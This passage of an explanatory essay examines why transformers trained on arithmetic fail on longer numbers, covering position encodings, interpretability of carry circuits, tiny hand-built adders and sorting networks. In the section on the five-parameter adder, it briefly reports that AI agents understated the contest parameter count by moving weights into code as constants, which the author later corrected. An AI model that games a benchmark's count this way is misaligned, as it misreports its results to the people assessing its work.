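- The remedy changes what training finds. A network trained with it learns a general column rule, while a network trained without it learns something else, such as a separate procedure for each length.

More than one of these can be true. With position coupling, a program outside the network does much of the alignment, regardless of what the network had learned without that help. It is harder to tell whether the unaided network had learned a column rule at all.

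### Why retraining can't answer this

Almost every test of a remedy trains a new network from random weights, so it gives no direct evidence about the old one. Suppose one network has learned a general column rule but has memorized where the matching digits are for each length up to ten. Another has memorized ten unrelated procedures, one for each length. Both add perfectly up to ten digits and fail at eleven. Retraining either one from scratch with position coupling discards its weights, so the result would be the same for both.

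Good performance on short inputs doesn't identify the mechanism either. Huang and colleagues show this with the task of an induction head, which is to output the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. A simple two-layer transformer can do this at every length. They also construct transformers that are correct up to length n/2 but fail at length n. In these, one attention head copies from the previous position early in the text, and another head takes over later. Tests on short inputs alone would not distinguish these transformers from the one that works at every length.

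*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* distinguishes whether a solution that works at every length exists from whether training selects it. This distinction matters in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where networks given the same index hints ranged from near-perfect to almost zero accuracy on 100-digit sums.

### Tests on the network that failed

To find out what an unaided network computes, researchers have to test it without changing its weights. They can, for example, take sums it already solves and present them in an unfamiliar layout. If it still adds them correctly, the layout isn't what causes it to fail on longer numbers. If it gets them wrong, a change of layout is enough to cause failure, though the network might also lack the column rule.

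Another test changes the position IDs and leaves the text alone. Take a network with a relative encoding, trained on reversed sums of up to ten digits. In an eleven-digit problem, the matching digits are 23 and 11 places back instead of the familiar 21 and 10, but a researcher can restore the familiar distances like this:

| Part of an eleven-digit problem | Ordinary IDs | Changed IDs |
| --- | --- | --- |
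| First operand | 1–11 | 2–12 |
| Plus sign | 12 | 12 |
| Second operand | 13–23 | 13–23 |
| Equals sign | 24 | 23 |
| Answer | 25–36 | 24–35 |

The two units digits are now 21 and 10 places before the equals sign, and the same distances hold in every later column. The plus and equals signs are 11 places apart, as they are in a ten-digit problem. If the network now adds correctly, it already had a column rule that works in an eleventh column, and it had failed only because the distances were wrong. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the last digit of each operand now shares an ID with the sign after it.

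The most direct test is to force the network to attend to the correct digits of a long sum and check whether it then writes the correct answer digit. This requires knowing which attention heads find the digits. No published study of the alignment remedies appears to report either this test or the change of IDs in the table.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* reports a cruder repair on a simpler task. A single attention head with learned absolute positions had to copy the token a fixed number of places back. It was perfect on the trained lengths, up to 16 tokens, but got about 7% right on longer sequences, where guessing would give 5%. Accuracy stayed at chance after each of three changes to the trained model: giving every token past the trained range the last trained position ID, rescaling the IDs, and interpolating between the trained vectors.

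But these changes also distort distances. Squeezing 48 tokens into the range of 16 IDs puts neighbouring tokens a third of an ID apart, while the head had learned to look back by whole IDs. The attention measurements are more informative. On longer texts, the head kept attending to a position inside the trained range, wherever the right token was. In this task, at least, the lookup was clearly the faulty step.

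### A tiny network and an extra zero

Shintani's experiment was a layout test of this kind. The network failed on sums that it could do once they had an extra leading zero. It was a tiny network, with one layer and 16 numbers to represent each token.

He also trained five other versions, three of which used simplified forms of published remedies. The last column gives the share of characters the network predicts correctly when given the correct preceding text. Each figure is the average of five runs.

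| Version | Two-digit layout | Three-digit layout | Characters right in three-digit layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute positions | 92.0% | 0.08% | 20.1% |
| Absolute positions, trained on both layouts | 58.9% | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| Shared positions, after position coupling | 79.9% | 0% | 33.2% |
| Digit-aware positions, after Abacus | 42.9% | 0.02% | 13.3% |
| Symmetry-aware positions, after Sabbaghi and colleagues | 74.8% | 0% | 35.7% |
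| No positions | 9.4% | 0.06% | 8.1% |

Only training on both layouts helped much, but it reduced accuracy on the original layout by a third. Shared positions increased the number of correct characters, but no complete answer was correct.

This may not contradict the results with position coupling and Abacus, because the experiments differ. Shintani describes his versions as inspired by the published methods, not as reproductions of them. The version modelled on Abacus learned fewer than half of its training problems, so its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about alignment. His networks also wrote their answers in ordinary digit order, which makes carries harder.

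The difference in training lengths may matter most. The published networks trained on a range of lengths, while all of Shintani's original problems had two digits per operand. The largest sum was 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1. These problems therefore don't distinguish a hundreds column from a place that records whether the tens produced a carry. Shintani's results show that shared positions aren't enough in every setting, but they don't overturn the positive findings.

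Shintani then repaired the network step by step, starting from a version with shared positions and both layouts. This version still used the hundreds place only as a carry marker. After he added examples aimed at this mistake, the network began to favour the true hundreds digit over the marker. Adding the same amount of duplicated training data had no such effect.

Fully correct answers were still rare, at 2.5% to 4.5%. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network now got the top two digits right 69% of the time, but the two lower digits were also right in only 5% of those cases. It had not learned to combine the two halves of the answer. Training on examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits helped most, raising exact match to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries. With the same kind of examples, a larger two-layer network reached 72% to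 75%. When its top two digits were right, nearly all its errors were in the tens digit alone. A final set of examples aimed at the tens digit raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

This network therefore lacked more than alignment. But each repair involved more training, so the faults found in the repaired networks may not all have existed in the original. The trouble with the lower digits could partly be a side effect of training on the examples that fixed the hundreds.

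Training on a few longer problems can also help larger networks. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* that relative position encodings let models trained on five-digit sums add 15-digit numbers, but they did not work for multiplication. The researchers then added 10 to 50 long examples to the training set, a method they call priming. Models otherwise trained on five-digit by three-digit multiplication could then multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit ones.

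Fifty examples are far too few to teach long multiplication from scratch, so most of the procedure must have come from the short problems. But a network trained without the long examples might not learn the same procedure, because those examples may steer training away from solutions that work only on short numbers.

### What researchers find inside networks that add

Researchers can look for a column rule directly by removing parts of a trained network and checking which sums go wrong. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) does this with two-layer networks that add three-digit numbers perfectly. These networks read the whole problem at once and produce all the answer digits together. The first layer mostly adds the two digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes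 each token separately) adds the carry.

When Kruthoff removed that last block, the networks still got 90% to 96% of the digits right in sums without carries. In sums with a single carry, the digit that should have received the carry was right only 10% to 14% of the time. Adding 1 to the network's output corrected almost all of these errors, so the networks were still finding and adding the right digits and had lost only the last step of the carry.

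Yet these networks didn't generalize to longer sums unless Kruthoff primed them by adding a tiny set of longer sums to the training data, or fine-tuned them. He notes that this makes "algorithm" too strong a word, strictly speaking. But this is some of the best evidence that a network can have a working carry step and still fail on longer numbers. The evidence would be stronger if Kruthoff had forced the network's attention onto the right digits of a longer sum and the carry step had still worked.

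The reverse also happens. A network can find all the right digits and apply an incomplete rule to them. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer network with three attention heads, trained only on five-digit sums with answers in ordinary order. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the heads read three neighbouring columns:

| Column | What the network takes from it | Possible results |
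| --- | --- | --- |
| The column of the answer digit | The last digit of the column's sum | 10 |
| The next column to the right | Whether it adds up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less | 3 |
| The column after that | Whether it adds up to 10 or more | 2 |

This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the feedforward block memorizes an answer digit for each, though they haven't tested this. They did confirm the role of the head that reads the answer digit's own column. Disabling it raised the average loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other heads raised it to 0.08.

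The rule works for most sums, but not for 445 + 555 = 1000. The leading 1 depends on a carry from the units that passes through the tens and the hundreds. The network uses only the thousands, hundreds and tens, so it misses the carry. The numbers are within the training lengths and the layout is familiar, so better alignment wouldn't help. The networks with index hints had a similar problem. They could add random 50-digit numbers but failed on the longest carry chains.

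A deeper network can learn a different rule. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) maps a two-layer network that also adds five-digit numbers. It classifies every column and combines the results from right to left before it writes the first digit, so it can follow a carry through all five columns. Large language models seem closer to the one-layer network because they look only one column ahead for carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* supports this limit by intervening on a model's circuits, and reports that it holds however the tokenizer groups the digits.

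Reversed answers remove the need to look ahead, but networks may still not learn the school method. *Shattered Compositionality* trained networks to add four numbers with reversed answers and replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random one. In the school method, the lower digits don't depend on the thousands digit. Yet the networks failed to learn the lower digits, and most stayed near chance after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Random labels might have disrupted training, so the study also tried keeping the correct labels and excluding the thousands digit from the loss. The lower digits still had an error rate of about 90%, the same as guessing.

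So the networks depended on learning the highest digit first, even though they wrote it last. Aligned digits and a helpful writing order therefore don't guarantee that a model learns the textbook algorithm. The finding may not apply to sums of two numbers with shared position IDs, where Cho and colleagues found attention patterns that fit that algorithm.

### The smallest adders

In very small transformers, we can see exactly where the alignment comes from. In AdderBoard, a contest maintained by Papailiopoulos, entrants try to build the transformer with the fewest parameters that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. They can either write the weights by hand or train them with a general-purpose method. In one version of the 2026 leaderboard, the smallest hand-written entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62.

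*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a five-parameter design. An AI agent worked out the design from the rules in eight minutes and set the weights by hand. The design got all 10,010 test sums right in each of three runs.

The input is always ten digits, a zero as separator, ten more digits and another zero. Each number starts with its units digit. If the token positions count from 0, the digits for column k are at these positions:

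$$k \text{ (first operand)}, \qquad k+11 \text{ (second operand)}, \qquad k+22 \text{ (answer)}$$

The position code is a fixed wave that repeats every 11 tokens, so the three matching digits have the same code. Ten digits plus one separator make 11 tokens, so the period hard-codes the distance between matching digits. This is in effect position coupling with a wave instead of a list of IDs. One attention head handles the next pair of digits and the other handles the carry, much as in the one-layer network that Cho and colleagues constructed.

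Ganesan tested only ten-digit sums, but the layout determines what would happen at other lengths. Shorter numbers would work if they were padded with leading zeros. With eleven-digit numbers, matching digits are 12 tokens apart, but the position code repeats every 11 tokens, so they no longer share a code. For the first answer digit, the network would add the hundreds digit of the first number to the tens digit of the second. At 21 digits the distance is 22, a multiple of 11, so matching digits have the same code again. However, digits eleven columns apart also share a code, so the network would mix them together.

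The network's carry rule is correct for any column of any sum. The network fails at eleven digits only because its position code fits ten. A designer could adapt the network to 20-digit numbers by changing the period to 21 and sharpening the attention, without changing the carry rule.

The contest counts none of this as parameters, because its rules exempt fixed position encodings. The rules do forbid code that pairs digits by hand outside the model, and the contest page lists digit alignment as one of three abilities that addition requires. Yet a fixed encoding with the right period supplies most of that ability without adding to the parameter count. The five weights still matter, since accuracy fell to zero when the agent replaced them with random values. The count also depends on where the designer stores the information. In a later session, agents lowered the reported count to one by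 moving four weights into the program as constants, and Ganesan restored the true total of five by counting those constants.

Like Cho and colleagues' construction, a hand-written network doesn't show that training would find the solution. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reports a trained network with 57 parameters that also got all 10,010 test sums right. It starts from random weights, but its position codes are fixed in advance. For column i, counted from 0, the code is

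$$\left(3.5\cos\frac{2\pi i}{10},\ 3.5\sin\frac{2\pi i}{10},\ 0.15\,i\right)$$

in both operands and in the answer. Training therefore doesn't have to discover which digits correspond. It has to learn how to use the codes, how to add digits and how to carry.

Even with this help, an earlier version with 75 parameters learned to add from only about one in ten random starts. Zarechnev then used many more problems with long carries early in training and phased them out on a fixed schedule. With this schedule, a 74-parameter version succeeded from all three starts. Three starts is a small sample, but the codes for matching digits worked the same way in both versions. Alignment was therefore already available before the change, and the improvement probably came from the training problems.

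These networks also put Shintani's result in perspective. His network was far larger than 57 parameters, so size alone can't explain why it failed.

### Two ways to sort a list

Zarechnev reports that the 57-parameter network handles carries differently from earlier, larger networks, although all of them add perfectly. Sorting is a clearer example of networks that have the same training score but use different algorithms.

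Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers (*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, 2026). Each number was a single token, and the networks had no position encoding. The task has no digits to line up, and the order of the input doesn't affect the answer, so alignment can't explain any failure.

The networks all trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their starting weights, and all reached 100% accuracy in training. When the researchers then removed the second layer's attention, some networks still sorted perfectly and the others failed almost completely, with hardly any in between. The networks that didn't need the second attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that needed it generalized almost perfectly.

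The gaps between neighbouring numbers explain this. If a list contains 32 numbers between 1 and 512, the average gap is about 16. With 256 numbers it is 2, and with all 512 every gap is 1. Networks that relied on one attention layer couldn't sort consecutive numbers such as 41, 42, 43, even in short lists. Such runs are rare in random short lists, so the flaw didn't affect the training score, but they are common in longer lists.

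This suggests also testing addition networks on rare problems at the trained length. The failure on 445 + 555 is one example. Such an error can't come from an unfamiliar layout, so it is evidence about the rule the network learned.

Gatmiry and colleagues also ran the kind of attention test that would be useful for addition. In 23 of the networks that used both layers, they forced the second layer to attend to a number they chose. The network then output that number almost every time, regardless of the gap. Forcing the first layer's attention, along a path that bypassed the second layer, sometimes worked when the gap was small but lost its effect as the gap grew.

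Changing the scale of the starting weights in each layer could steer training towards either algorithm. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one attention layer generalized better to longer lists than those that relied on more.

A small change unrelated to the task can switch a network from one sorting algorithm to another. This makes it plausible that index hints or shared IDs do the same for addition, but it doesn't prove it.

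### Does any failure prove that a network hasn't learned to add?

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, argues that it does. For a rule without exceptions, Wei writes, any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has not learned the rule at all and has only picked up a statistical pattern. A child who understands addition doesn't occasionally answer 5 to 2 + 2. On this view, new position encodings are patches, some of which extend the range to two or three times the training length before failing. (Position coupling and Abacus embeddings have reached six to seven times.)

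Wei defines success as giving the right output for every input at every length. By that definition, a network that fails on 32-digit numbers hasn't learned addition, regardless of how it computes its answers. This is a reasonable standard for someone who needs correct answers.

A network that fails on longer sums may still have learned more than a statistical pattern. Every weight in Ganesan's adder is known, so we can tell that it has a correct rule for adding and carrying, yet it would still fail on eleven-digit numbers. Nobody trained that network, but Kruthoff's networks learned a carry step from examples and also failed on longer sums. Occasional errors don't prove that a network lacks the right rule either. A network that applied the rule with one random error in every 10,000 digits would get about 1% of hundred-digit sums wrong. The carry errors of large language models cluster where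 a column's total only just reaches or misses 10, and they look more like these random errors than like memorized answers.

Wei's argument is stronger when a network fails in a familiar layout. The one-layer network that can't add 445 and 555 has the wrong rule, and so do the networks that can't sort consecutive numbers.

Wei also proposes an alternative to the transformer that learns one small rule, applies it at every place to the neighbouring cells, and repeats this until nothing changes. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. This shows that a network can learn a column rule from short examples and apply it without error to much longer ones. However, the design itself makes every place follow the same rule and lets only neighbours interact. Such a rule can add two digits directly only if the input puts them close together, whereas a transformer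 reading two 100-digit numbers in a line of text has to find matching digits about 100 tokens apart.
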